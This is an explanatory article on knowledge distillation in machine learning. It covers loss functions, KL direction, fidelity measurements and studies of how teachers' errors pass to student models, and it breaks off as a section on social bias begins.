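# What a distilled model inherits from its teacher and what it loses: biases, errors, rare skills, calibration and safety behaviour

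## How does distillation work, and how can inheritance be measured?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and needs less computing power to run. Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil published the idea in 2006, compressing ensembles of thousands of simple models into one network. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave it its present name and form in 2015. Much of its use today is with language models, the systems behind chatbots, which read and write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

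A student model often scores close to its teacher on a standard benchmark, but that single score doesn't show whether the student repeats the teacher's mistakes and social biases, has lost skills that its training rarely exercised, is over- or underconfident, or answers harmful requests that the teacher would decline. Whether the student inherited a trait is a causal question, which depends on what signal passed from teacher to student and what the same training would have produced without it.

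### Hard targets, soft targets and the standard loss

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the teacher computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the logits are 5 for Canberra, 3 for Sydney and 0 for Perth, and we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. A hard target keeps only one token, here Canberra. A soft target is the whole distribution, so the student can also learn from it that Sydney is a much likelier answer than Perth. Hinton and his co-authors explained the success of distillation partly by these ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers. In this example, the ratios also pass on the common human error of thinking that Sydney is the capital.

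Developers can flatten the teacher's distribution by dividing every logit z by a number τ, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

At τ = 4 the three probabilities become 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15, so the unlikely answers weigh more in training. As τ grows without limit, the student matches every logit with equal weight, however little that token matters to the prediction. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends a moderate value such as 4 for a student much smaller than its teacher, so that the student can use its limited capacity on the teacher's top few answers. That advice comes from image classifiers. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) covers language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and reports the best students at τ = 1.

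The standard training objective, or loss, mixes the teacher's signal with the true answer:

loss = (1 − α) × H(y, q) + α × τ² × KL(p ‖ q)

Here y is the true label, p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. The first term uses temperature 1 and the second uses temperature τ. H is the cross-entropy, which equals −log q(y) when there is a single right answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. The factor τ² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures, and some papers leave it out. Many papers write the second term as a cross-entropy between teacher and student, which differs from the KL only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so the training is the same.

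The weight α runs from 0 (ordinary training on labels) to 1 (pure distillation), though Stanton and colleagues attach α to the label term instead. The setting matters when measuring inheritance because a student that also sees true labels could resemble its teacher because of either the teacher's outputs or the labels. For that reason, Stanton and colleagues and Busbridge and colleagues both gave the teacher's term full weight in their main experiments.

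### Text written by the teacher, text written by the student

A developer who reaches the teacher only through a commercial service often gets only its text. The teacher then answers a list of prompts, called the transfer set, and the student trains on those answers token by token, with each token as a hard target. If the teacher samples from its own distribution, many answers to the same prompt approximate the soft target, so about 12 completions in 100 would name Sydney. With one answer per prompt, or with a filter that removes wrong answers, the student learns from only part of the distribution.

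Filters can also miss faulty reasoning. Developers now often train students on reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer. *Compress-Distill* (2026) describes a method that checks the teacher's final answer against the known one, then shortens the trace to save cost. If the shortening dropped a case from a proof or added a made-up constant, the example would still be well formed and have a correct answer, and the student would learn to imitate the faulty working.

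In off-policy distillation, the student trains on texts it did not write, which can cause problems when it generates text alone. If it departs from what the teacher would typically write on one token in a hundred, and these slips are independent, about 87% of its 200-token answers will contain at least one slip. After a slip, the student is continuing a text unlike any in its training data, so one slip can lead to another. Researchers call this exposure bias.

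On-policy distillation trains the student on answers it writes itself, so that the teacher corrects it in the situations its own mistakes create. The student produces an answer, the teacher computes its own next-token distribution at every position, and training moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's. The process then repeats with a new answer. The method needs a teacher that can score arbitrary text and run throughout training, which rules it out for most developers who can only buy finished answers.

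### Forward and reverse KL

The divergence in the loss has a direction. For teacher distribution p and student distribution q over the same tokens,

forward KL = KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

reverse KL = KL(q ‖ p) = Σₓ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x) ]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the teacher's and student's distributions are identical. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it grows large when the student almost never produces tokens that the teacher produces often. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it grows large when the student produces tokens that the teacher almost never does. The choice between them can change how two students rank. In an invented example of this, the teacher continues a sentence in two ways with probability 0.49 each and in a third way with probability 0.02.

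| Student | Its probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: settles on one continuation | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Spread: covers everything | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The spread student is the better copy under forward KL, even though it produces the odd third continuation a third of the time. The narrow student is better under reverse KL, even though it has nearly dropped half of the teacher's behaviour. A small student cannot match everything the teacher does, so the direction of the KL influences whether it loses some of the teacher's behaviour or adds behaviour of its own.

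Over whole texts, forward KL is an average over what the teacher would write, and reverse KL is an average over what the student would write. Forward KL therefore suits off-policy training, and reverse KL suits on-policy training. This pairing is convenient but not required, because a developer who has the teacher's probabilities can compute either divergence at each token of any text.

### Where developers use distillation

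According to Busbridge and colleagues, distillation during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, produced better models than ordinary pretraining in the Gemma, Gemini, Minitron and AFM language-model families. They also cite one group that found the opposite. Their controlled experiments partly explain the conflict. When computing power is limited, distillation works better if a teacher already exists or will be used to train several students, but ordinary training catches up given enough data or computing power.

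The oldest use of distillation is making small versions of large models. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, adds reasoning models, coding agents that operate software tools, assistants for particular professions, safety models and synthetic-data pipelines, in which one model writes training material for another. A team that trains a model on text written by another model is distilling, even if it doesn't use the word, and its model can pick up traits from the one that wrote the text.

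### The retention assumption

In a position paper, Wang challenges an assumption that evaluations tend to leave unstated. Let T be the teacher, S the student and m the main metric, such as accuracy. The usual evidence for a successful distillation is that m(S) ≈ m(T). Let c be some other ability that matters in use, such as recognising a question the model cannot answer. The retention assumption is that m(S) ≈ m(T) implies c(S) ≈ c(T).

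Wang treats distillation as a lossy projection to show why this does not follow. On a given input, one could observe many things about a model, including its answer, its confidence, the documents it consulted and whether it refused. Training selects some of these and pushes the student towards the teacher on them, for the inputs in the transfer set. Two quite different models can therefore match on everything that training compares. An ability can be lost in two ways. The training signal may not contain it, as when a student sees final answers and the ability lies in checking them. Or the signal may contain it but the transfer set hardly ever calls on it, as when a student imitates full distributions but only on easy questions.

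Wang then defines the loss outside the main metric for an ability c:

Δ(T, S; D) = E over x ∼ D of d( φ(T, x), φ(S, x) )

Δ is the average difference between teacher and student, according to a measure d, in something observable φ over a set of inputs D. The ability matters on the inputs in D, and φ stands in for that ability (a stated confidence, for example). Δ can be large even when m(S) ≈ m(T).

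The argument is logically sound, and hardly anyone would dispute it, but how often the losses are large is an empirical question. Wang describes his survey of 50 papers as a representative checklist, not a systematic review. The formula also has two limits. First, Δ is a distance without a sign, so a student that stops repeating one of the teacher's errors scores like a student that has lost a skill. Wang accepts that some divergence is correction, and his proposed reporting statement has an entry for it. Second, Δ compares two finished models, so it doesn't show what caused the difference.

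### Fidelity

The usual starting point for measuring such differences is the 2021 work of Stanton and colleagues. Earlier papers had mostly focused on the student's accuracy. Stanton and colleagues separated this, which they called generalisation, from fidelity, which is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's. They measured fidelity by top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which teacher and student give the same first choice, and by average forward KL divergence.

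They started with an easy case, training a small network on 200 handwritten digits to about 85% accuracy and distilling it into a network with the same architecture using a very large set of other characters. The student gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99% of test images, mistakes included. They then moved to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and to a much deeper network. Teacher and student again had the same architecture, so the student could in principle have copied its teacher exactly. But agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the transfer set. With a teacher that combined five networks, the best of many recipes reached 86% agreement.

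The student in the single-teacher experiment was sometimes more accurate than its teacher. This can only happen when the student copies the teacher imperfectly, since a perfect copy would have the same accuracy.

The researchers tested several explanations for why the student failed to copy the teacher. Larger students gained only two or three points of agreement, so lack of capacity was not the main cause. More data helped a little on test images but made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the training images. The most informative experiment used a smaller network. A student with the teacher's architecture agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. The researchers then started the student's weights part of the way between random values and the teacher's final weights. When the student started a quarter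 of the way or less, it still settled on a poor match, but when it started 37.5% of the way, it reached nearly 100% agreement. So a near-perfect solution existed, but the training procedure did not find it from an ordinary starting point.

High agreement can also mislead, because two accurate models will agree often even if neither learned from the other. Consider three models trained separately, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, so the second looks like the better copy of the third. To control for this effect, Stanton and colleagues trained another student on an independent teacher by the same procedure and compared it with the original teacher. This student often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as the student trained to imitate it. In those cases, most of the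 agreement came from both models being right.

These were classifiers, small by present standards and mostly for images, but later work has extended the main finding. Busbridge and colleagues found that in language models, the KL divergence between teacher and student rises as the teacher gets better, and that past a certain point a stronger teacher produces a worse student. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) reports that, across more than 4,000 image, audio and language models, distillation often made students only marginally more like their teachers. Its controls include students trained on uninformative targets.

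### Distilled code models: equal accuracy, different behaviour

Wang's example of a loss that accuracy conceals comes from software engineering. *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) examines students of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two models that classify program code. Three published distillation methods, Compressor, AVATAR and MORPH, produced the students. Some are very small; Compressor, for example, shrinks CodeBERT from 476 megabytes to 3. The two tasks were clone detection, which means deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and vulnerability prediction, which means deciding whether a function contains a security flaw.

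Awal and colleagues ran teacher and student on identical inputs and checked four relations. The student should give the same label as the teacher, and its distribution should lie within a forward KL of 0.5 of the teacher's. Where the teacher is highly confident, the student should choose the same label and be as confident, by the same threshold. The two models should also be about equally accurate within each band of the teacher's confidence. The table gives the students' ranges for accuracy, labels and confident answers.

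| Task | Accuracy lost by the student | Inputs with a different label | Confident teacher answers that the student failed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 0.2 to 3.6 points | 3% to 7% | 3% to 6% |
| Vulnerability prediction | 0.5 to 2.5 points | 29% to 36% | 43% to 62% (GraphCodeBERT only) |

The much-quoted figure of 62% is in the bottom right-hand corner of this table. It is for one student (GraphCodeBERT compressed by AVATAR), on one task and one of the four relations, and it includes cases where the student gave the same label as the teacher but with less confidence. The teacher was right on 60.8% of test functions, so a less confident student may not be worse.

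The label column is the stronger evidence. On vulnerability prediction, students within 2.5 points of their teacher's accuracy predicted a different label on about a third of inputs. The task explains part of this. Teachers and students were right only about 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and two such models with unrelated errors would disagree on roughly 48% of inputs, more than the third observed. Labels also differ easily when a model is unsure. The CodeBERT teacher never reached high confidence on this task, and one of its students chose a different label on 29% of inputs, although no input exceeded the KL limit. Many of those disagreements were presumably between near-even guesses on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

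Awal and colleagues also attacked the models by renaming variables and making other edits that don't change what a program does. One such attack on clone detection with CodeBERT overturned 16.9% of the teacher's correct answers, 48.6% of the AVATAR student's and 33.2% of the MORPH student's. The abstract describes the largest gap as a 285% greater drop, but 48.6% is a little under three times 16.9%. Other settings showed smaller gaps. For GraphCodeBERT on vulnerability prediction, the attacks succeeded about as often against the teacher as against the AVATAR student, and in a few clone-detection tests the teacher did worse than a student. Panichella's *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks* (2025), which introduced MORPH, had already reported that compressed code models were four times less robust than the originals to such edits as replacing parameter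 names with synonyms.

Both studies show that models with equal accuracy can differ in robustness, but they do not show that distillation caused the difference. A network of a few megabytes might be just as fragile after ordinary training on labels, in which case its small size would be the cause.

### Which comparisons separate inheritance from ordinary training damage?

The effect of a teacher's signal can be measured by comparing the distilled student with a control student trained without that signal. The simplest control has the same architecture and training data but learns from the true labels instead of the teacher's outputs. *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks* (2025) used this design with students of 0.6 million to 124 million parameters. The distilled students outperformed the conventionally trained ones, so the teacher's signal improved accuracy.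 This comparison doesn't show whether the students inherited anything specific to that teacher, since another competent teacher might have helped as much.

The problem is worse when the student is an already trained language model with its own tendencies, because further training (fine-tuning) on almost any new material can change them. Suppose researchers count how often a model gives the popular wrong answer to a set of trick questions. The numbers in this table are invented.

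| Model | Popular wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Teacher A | 30% |
| Student before distillation | 12% |
| Student after distillation from teacher A | 28% |
| Same student, trained on the same prompts with answers written by people | 25% |
| Teacher B | 10% |
| Same student, distilled from teacher B | 26% |

Most of the rise in the student's error rate is damage that this amount of fine-tuning does even without a teacher. Teacher A makes the popular mistake in 30% of cases and its student in 28%, which is 16 points higher than before distillation. But the rate also rose by 13 points in the student trained on human answers. Comparing only teacher A and its student, even with a test before distillation, would therefore make it look as if the student had copied the teacher's weakness. Teacher B makes the mistake in only 10% of cases, yet its student ends at 26%. The teachers differ by 20 points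 and their students by only 2, a gap too small to trust without several repeated training runs.

When the control student is trained on human answers, a gap between it and the distilled student could come from differences in length, style or difficulty between those answers and the teacher's. A control trained on another teacher's answers has also learned from machine-written text, so any remaining gap depends more closely on the particular teacher. For this comparison to work, the second teacher must differ from the first in the trait under study but have about the same general ability, because a difference in ability can itself change agreement rates.

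Missing controls can also hide inheritance. If fine-tuning reduces a student's bias but the teacher's outputs restore it, the student shows the bias at the same rate before and after distillation and may seem unaffected. Similar rates also don't establish that the student makes the same mistakes as the teacher. In the trick-question example, 28% and 30% could refer to largely different questions, and only a question-by-question comparison can show whether the mistakes are the same.

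*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares 284 coding runs by a teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 498 by SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student trained on the teacher's recorded runs, on a benchmark of real software bugs. The student used the teacher's full range of actions but chose among them less evenly, with entropy 0.41 bits lower. Its successful runs shared a fraction of 0.204 of the teacher's patterns of tool use, and its failed runs 0.193. The paper suggests that closer imitation of procedure could therefore raise success rates, but a gap of 0.01 is weak evidence for that, and it might arise because easier bugs call for more standard procedures. The shared range of actions may not be specific to this teacher either. A student of another agent with the same tools would probably have acquired it too, and comparing one teacher with its own student cannot rule that out.

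## Why do a teacher's mistakes carry over to the student?

### How the label and the teacher share the target

A teacher's mistake reaches the student through the training target. At temperature 1, training on the standard loss has the same effect as training on one blended distribution:

target = (1 − α) × label + α × teacher

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and A is correct. The label gives A a probability of 1 and the others 0, while the teacher gives the three answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The teacher wrongly favours B, and α determines how much that error affects the student.

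| α | A (true) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (label only) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 2/3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 1 (teacher only) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Suppose the student's training target gives weight α to the teacher's probabilities and 1 − α to the true label. If the teacher's probability for a wrong answer is higher than for the true one by a gap g, the target also ranks the wrong answer higher once α exceeds 1 / (1 + g). With a gap of 0.5, the switch comes at α = 2/3, so the target favours the true answer at α = 0.5 and the wrong one at α = 0.9. The gap can't exceed 1, so the true answer always ranks higher when α is below 0.5. At α = 0.9, a gap of just over 0.11 is enough for the wrong answer to rank higher.

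Even when the labelled answer has the highest probability in the target, the teacher's mistake affects what the student learns. At α = 0.5 the target gives B a probability of 0.35, while the label alone would give it zero. A student that is unsure about a similar new question will therefore lean towards B rather than C.

Language-model distillation often has no true labels, so the student trains only on the teacher's outputs (α = 1). A team that collects a teacher's answers to 100,000 open-ended prompts, for example, has no reference answers to correct the teacher's mistakes. Filtering out answers that fail a check removes some of those mistakes, but only for questions with checkable answers.

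### Random slips and systematic errors

More data removes only some mistakes. Suppose a teacher answers one question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise gives one of ten wrong answers, each 4% of the time. In 100 samples, the right answer appears about 60 times and each wrong one about 4 times, so the student's most likely answer will be right. If the student always gives that answer, it will do better on this question than its teacher. If it samples from the distribution it has copied, it will be wrong as often as the teacher.

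Suppose the teacher answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70%. Training on more samples only teaches the student to match that 70% rate more precisely. A team without labels could sample several answers to each question and keep the most common one, which would remove scattered mistakes but keep the systematic error.

Even when the teacher answers each question only once, its random mistakes on similar questions push the student in different directions and largely cancel out, whereas a false rule the teacher has learned pushes the student in the same direction every time.

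### An experiment with more than 4,000 models

Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how much of a teacher's behaviour, right and wrong, passes to the student through the loss. They tested 22 set-ups across seven datasets of images, sounds and text. In the main experiments, the student had the teacher's architecture and starting weights, so it had the capacity to copy the teacher exactly. It learned from both the true labels and the teacher, with α at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and the temperature at 1. For most set-ups, they trained three teachers, and ten students per teacher at each value of α.

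They compared these students with two controls. The first was trained on labels alone, starting from the teacher's initial weights but with the training examples in a different order. It shows how often two similar models agree just because they were trained on the same data. The second kept the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's distribution with a uniform one, which contains no information about the teacher. With ten classes and α = 0.1, its target puts 0.91 on the true class and 0.01 on each of the others. This is called label smoothing, and it often improves accuracy by itself.

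The researchers counted knowledge as transferred only if the student was significantly closer to the teacher than both controls were, on most of four measures of similarity. They then split the test inputs according to whether the teacher was right and computed two differences:

Δcorrect = student's agreement with teacher − control's agreement with teacher, where the teacher is right

Δincorrect = student's agreement with teacher − control's agreement with teacher, where the teacher is wrong

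Negative asymmetric transfer means that the student has moved closer to the teacher and has picked up proportionally more of the teacher's mistakes than of its right answers (Δincorrect is larger than Δcorrect).

The table shows the first teacher in each of six settings. The accuracy columns give the best result across the three values of α, and the last column uses α = 0.9.

| Task | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, uniform target | Accuracy, distilled | Agreement with teacher, labels only → distilled |
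|---|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits (SVHN) | 95.2% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 95.5% → 95.8% |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 60.5% | 60.7% | 60.5% | 84.7% → 84.9% |
| TinyImageNet, distorted training images | 64.0% | 65.7% | 64.4% | 80.4% → 86.4% |
| Spoken words (SpeechCommands) | 87.0% | 89.2% | 88.7% | 85.6% → 88.6% |
| City noises (UrbanSound8K) | 79.5% | 80.8% | 79.6% | 80.8% → 82.0% |
| Next letter in Shakespeare | 57.4% | 57.8% | 58.3% | 75.4% → 81.8% |

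In five of the six settings, students trained on the uniform target were more accurate than students trained on the teacher's outputs. An accuracy gain after distillation is therefore poor evidence that the student learned anything from its teacher. The teacher did help on Shakespeare, and also when a large network taught a smaller one on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. On ImageNet, the distilled students reached 70.3% accuracy, against 68.4% for those trained on the uniform target.

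Agreement rose most when the student saw the teacher's errors during training. The ordinary TinyImageNet teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly but only 60.5% of the test images. Its outputs on the training images were almost identical to the labels, so the student never saw most of its mistakes. At α = 0.9, Δincorrect was about 0.2 points.

The researchers then trained new teachers with RandAugment, which distorts the training images at random. These teachers got only 84% of the training images right, so their outputs on those images now contained errors and uncertainty for the student to copy, and Δincorrect rose to about 12 points. The new teachers were more accurate than the earlier ones on the test images, at 63.9% or more, but they passed on more of their mistakes.

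The house-number results followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The teacher with the highest training loss passed on the most, with a clear tilt towards its errors, and the teacher with the lowest passed on very little. In audio, all three SpeechCommands teachers transferred behaviour at every value of α, and the tilt grew with α. The UrbanSound8K results were similar but weaker, and the size of the tilt depended on which controls the researchers included. Transfer in the text model also tilted strongly towards errors, with Δincorrect of up to 10 points and Δcorrect of just over 2.

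### What the gradient explains

Mason-Williams and colleagues trace the effect to the gradient, which tells the training procedure how to change each of the student's logits. For answer k, with student probability qₖ, teacher probability pₖ and label yₖ, it is

∂L/∂zₖ = (1 − α)(qₖ − yₖ) + α(qₖ − pₖ)

For a wrong answer, yₖ is 0, so the gradient is qₖ − αpₖ and training stops changing the logit when qₖ = αpₖ. In the three-answer example with α = 0.5, this happens when the student gives B a probability of 0.35, as in the first table.

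The formula explains why a teacher's wrong answer attracts the student, but not why mistakes should transfer more than right answers. The difference probably comes from the labels. When the teacher is right, the label gives the same answer, so the control is trained towards it too, whereas only the distilled student is trained towards the teacher's mistakes. The researchers present the gradient as a mechanism consistent with their results and don't claim that error transfer is unavoidable.

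### A planted error

Agreement rates can't show that one specific mistake passed from teacher to student, so Mason-Williams and colleagues put one in the teacher's training data by replacing every "the" in the Shakespeare text with "tha". They then counted how students and controls completed "th" in unaltered prompts.

| Model | Completions with "tha" | Completions with "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the planted error | 454 | 285 |
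| Control, labels only | 106 | 665 |
| Control, uniform target, α = 0.9 | 127 | 826 |
| Student, α = 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Student, α = 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Student, α = 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

The controls presumably wrote "tha" at the start of words such as "that" and "than". At α = 0.1 the student was no different from the label-only control. At α = 0.5 it moved about a quarter of the way to the teacher's count, and at α = 0.9 about 95% of the way. This is better evidence of cause than any agreement rate, because the controls differed from the students only in lacking this teacher's signal. However, the experiment covered only one perfectly consistent error in a very small model, and consistent errors should transfer best.

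### Is part of the asymmetry a ceiling effect?

A simpler reason to expect Δincorrect to be larger than Δcorrect is that agreement has more room to rise on inputs the teacher gets wrong. Even without distillation, two competent models agree on most inputs that one gets right, so distillation can't raise agreement much there. On inputs the teacher gets wrong, they agree only if they make the same mistake. This possibility doesn't appear in the paper's discussion or limitations, but the paper's figures allow a rough check.

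The TinyImageNet teacher trained on distorted images was right on 63.9% of the test images and the label-only control on 64.0%, and the two agreed on 80.4%. It follows that the control matched the teacher on at least 85% of the images the teacher got right and at most 73% of those it got wrong. Agreement with the teacher therefore had at most 15 points of room to rise on the teacher's right answers, and at least 27 points on its mistakes.

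Distillation raised overall agreement by 6 points. If agreement on mistakes rose by 12 points, agreement on right answers must have risen by about 2.6. Whether that is lopsided relative to the room available depends on how often the control was right when the teacher was wrong:

| Control right when teacher wrong | Share of the possible rise achieved, teacher's mistakes | Share of the possible rise achieved, teacher's right answers |
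|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 27% | 48% |
| 20% of the time | 35% | 23% |

Under the first assumption the asymmetry reverses, and under the second it shrinks but remains. The claim that distillation favours errors therefore holds when measured in percentage points, but a ceiling effect could explain much of it. The planted-error result doesn't depend on this question.

The students also made no more mistakes than the controls. In this setting the distilled student at α = 0.9 was 64.2% accurate, against 64.0% for the label-only control, but it shared more errors with the teacher. The reported accuracies imply that between a third and a half of these extra shared errors were on images the control got right, and the rest were on images where the control made a different error. Anyone who uses the teacher to check the student's work will therefore miss more of the student's errors.

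### Student size, temperature and inner layers

Smaller students copied fewer of the teacher's correct predictions and fewer of its errors. When Mason-Williams and colleagues increased the width of the Shakespeare student from 10% to 100% of the teacher's, at α = 0.9, Δcorrect grew about 2.4-fold and Δincorrect more than fivefold. A more capable student can imitate its teacher more closely, including the teacher's errors.

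Raising the temperature weakened the transfer, but Δincorrect stayed larger than Δcorrect. With a half-width student, the largest Δcorrect fell from 1.85 points at τ = 1 to 0.85 at τ = 2 and 0.11 at τ = 4, while the largest Δincorrect fell from 6.32 to 3.80 and 2.20. Some of this fall may come from the loss function. The formula printed in the paper omits the factor τ², although a later passage refers to it, and without that factor the teacher's term gets weaker as the temperature rises.

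Training a student to match the teacher's internal activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute, also passes on mistakes. When Mason-Williams and colleagues matched one inner block of the Shakespeare model, the block that made the student more like the teacher also produced the larger tilt towards errors. *Knowledge Distillation from Internal Representations* (2019) reported that, on the 3,463 examples the teacher got wrong, a student matched to the teacher's internals made more mistakes than one that learned only from soft targets.

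### Errors the student never makes

In all these experiments the students trained on fixed data. On-policy distillation with reverse KL changes which errors can pass, because reverse KL weights each answer by the student's own probability. The gradient for answer k is

∂KL(q ‖ p)/∂zₖ = qₖ × [ log(qₖ / pₖ) − KL(q ‖ p) ]

Suppose the teacher gives a wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 30%, while the student gives the wrong answer only 0.05% of the time. Forward KL pushes the student towards the mistake with a strength of 0.70. Reverse KL pushes with a strength of about 0.004, more than 150 times weaker, because its push is multiplied by qₖ, the student's small probability of giving the wrong answer.

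*ErrOPD* (2026) tested on-policy distillation with reverse KL on Qwen3, a family of open language models, varying how often the student made the teacher's error before distillation. Every student that initially made the error in at least 0.11% of its samples reached at least half the teacher's error rate within 42 training steps. A student that didn't make the error beforehand did not pick it up. The threshold for picking up the error was an initial rate between 0.05% and 0.11%, or between 0.09% and 0.33% for a Qwen3.5-4B student.

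Testing can miss a rare inherited error. One that occurs in 0.11% of samples has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 100 samples, so a developer could easily conclude that the student doesn't have it. Distillation can also introduce one error while correcting another. In one experiment, the student tended to run past the end of a list, while the teacher tended to end the list too early, which the student never did. Distillation stopped the student from running on but also taught it to stop early. A teacher that didn't stop early corrected the student just as completely without passing on an error. The same parameters affect many of the student's decisions, so training that changes a common decision can also change a rare one.

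### Wrong reasoning traces that teach almost as well as right ones

The results so far suggest that developers should remove wrong answers from the training data, and many do. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this filter in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems. An automatic checker found 22,222 correct final answers and 25,778 wrong ones. The researchers then trained separate copies of each student on only the correct solutions or only the wrong ones. These solutions were the only labels, so this is distillation with hard targets and α = 1.

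The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks that the students had not trained on.

| Student | Before training | Trained on correct solutions | Trained on wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across these students and two versions of the training loss, training on wrong solutions produced 94.7% of the improvement that training on correct ones did. Llama had the lowest share in the table, a little under 80%. The result also held with a teacher from another model family, Gemma, and with science questions instead of maths.

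The same study also measured accuracy on the training problems themselves. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of them before training, 36.4% after training on correct solutions and 34.6% after training on wrong ones. If the student had simply memorised the wrong answers, its accuracy on these problems should have fallen sharply.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the students mostly learned how to work through a problem step by step. As evidence, they trained some students only on problems that the untrained model already solved at least seven times out of eight. Those students had few new answers to learn, but they improved about as much as students trained on a random selection of problems.

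Most of the steps in the wrong solutions were also sound. In one example, the problem asks for a long product in which neighbouring factors cancel. The teacher spots the pattern, writes out the terms and cancels them correctly, but starts counting from 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502. Almost every line is worth imitating, and slips like this probably differ from one solution to the next. The researchers accept that their conclusion applies to localised errors by a competent teacher, not to reasoning that has broken down entirely.

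The study measured accuracy, so it does not show whether students repeated the teacher's particular mistakes. After training on wrong solutions, Qwen3-4B still failed on about 65% of the training problems, and some of those failures could be copies of the teacher's errors. The set of wrong solutions also probably covered harder problems on average, because a problem that the teacher always solves contributes no wrong solutions. If harder problems make better training material, that would hide some of the harm from the errors.

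### False facts in a model's own reasoning

Factual errors may behave differently from calculation errors. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering knowledge questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a question and training makes the successful ones more likely. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a model could write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, name the right mountain and be rewarded for the whole text.

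Such false statements appeared in roughly 25% to 55% of the reasoning sentences. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to extract them and turn each into a multiple-choice question with the false claim among the options. They then compared how often the model chose the false claim just before the rewarded update and at later points in training. The rate rose by 4.83 points on average across six models and two datasets. It rose by only 0.17 points for false claims the model made on questions outside its training set.

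Models memorised claims they had retracted in the same text about as strongly as claims they had let stand, with a gap of about 0.1 points. They also became less likely to choose "none of the above" when it was correct, by an average of 7.23 points. A second pass through the training data did not make the memorised claims fade.

The multiple-choice test is an indirect measure, because a model that picks a false claim from a list may never write it unprompted. But Atmakuru and Goyal found that the models also became more likely to generate the claims after the rewarded update, so the test format is less likely to have produced the effect.

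The model in this experiment trained on its own text, with no separate teacher, so this is not distillation. The same mechanism could still operate in distillation, since a filter on final answers lets through false asides and claims the teacher later withdrew. The effect might be weaker there, because a model already gives some probability to a false claim it invents, while a student may give its teacher's claim almost none.

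### When errors in the data matter

The maths and knowledge results probably differ because the student has to remember different things. A student that learns from a solution with a wrong starting index can still use the method on the next problem, where that index is irrelevant. To answer a question about Mount Everest, the student needs to recall the claim itself, so a false claim does direct harm. The science experiments by Yu and colleagues don't settle this. Their students scored about as well on general knowledge after training on wrong answers as after training on right ones, but a handful of memorised falsehoods would hardly change the score on a broad benchmark.

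The students' starting points differed too. The maths students began far below their teacher and gained around 20 points from learning to write out their working, which would outweigh a few copied errors. The students of Mason-Williams and colleagues were already about as accurate as their teachers without distillation, so they had little to gain, and most of the effect the researchers could see was copied errors.

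The share of wrong answers in the training data is a poor guide to how much they will harm the student. A set that is half wrong may do little damage if the errors are scattered slips in otherwise sound work, while a much cleaner set may do more if the teacher makes the same mistake every time a subject comes up. Sampling the teacher repeatedly on the same prompts helps developers tell the two kinds of error apart, because systematic errors recur while scattered slips vary from sample to sample. Developers still need a source other than the teacher to find out whether a repeated answer is wrong.

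## Are social biases copied, amplified or reduced?

In these studies, social bias means that a model treats people, or text about people, differently because of the group they belong to. Some researchers ask a model whether it agrees with stereotypes and count how often it does. Others compare a classifier's mistakes across groups, such as how often it misjudges younger and older people. Others check whether a model stores words for men closer to words for careers than it stores words for women. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

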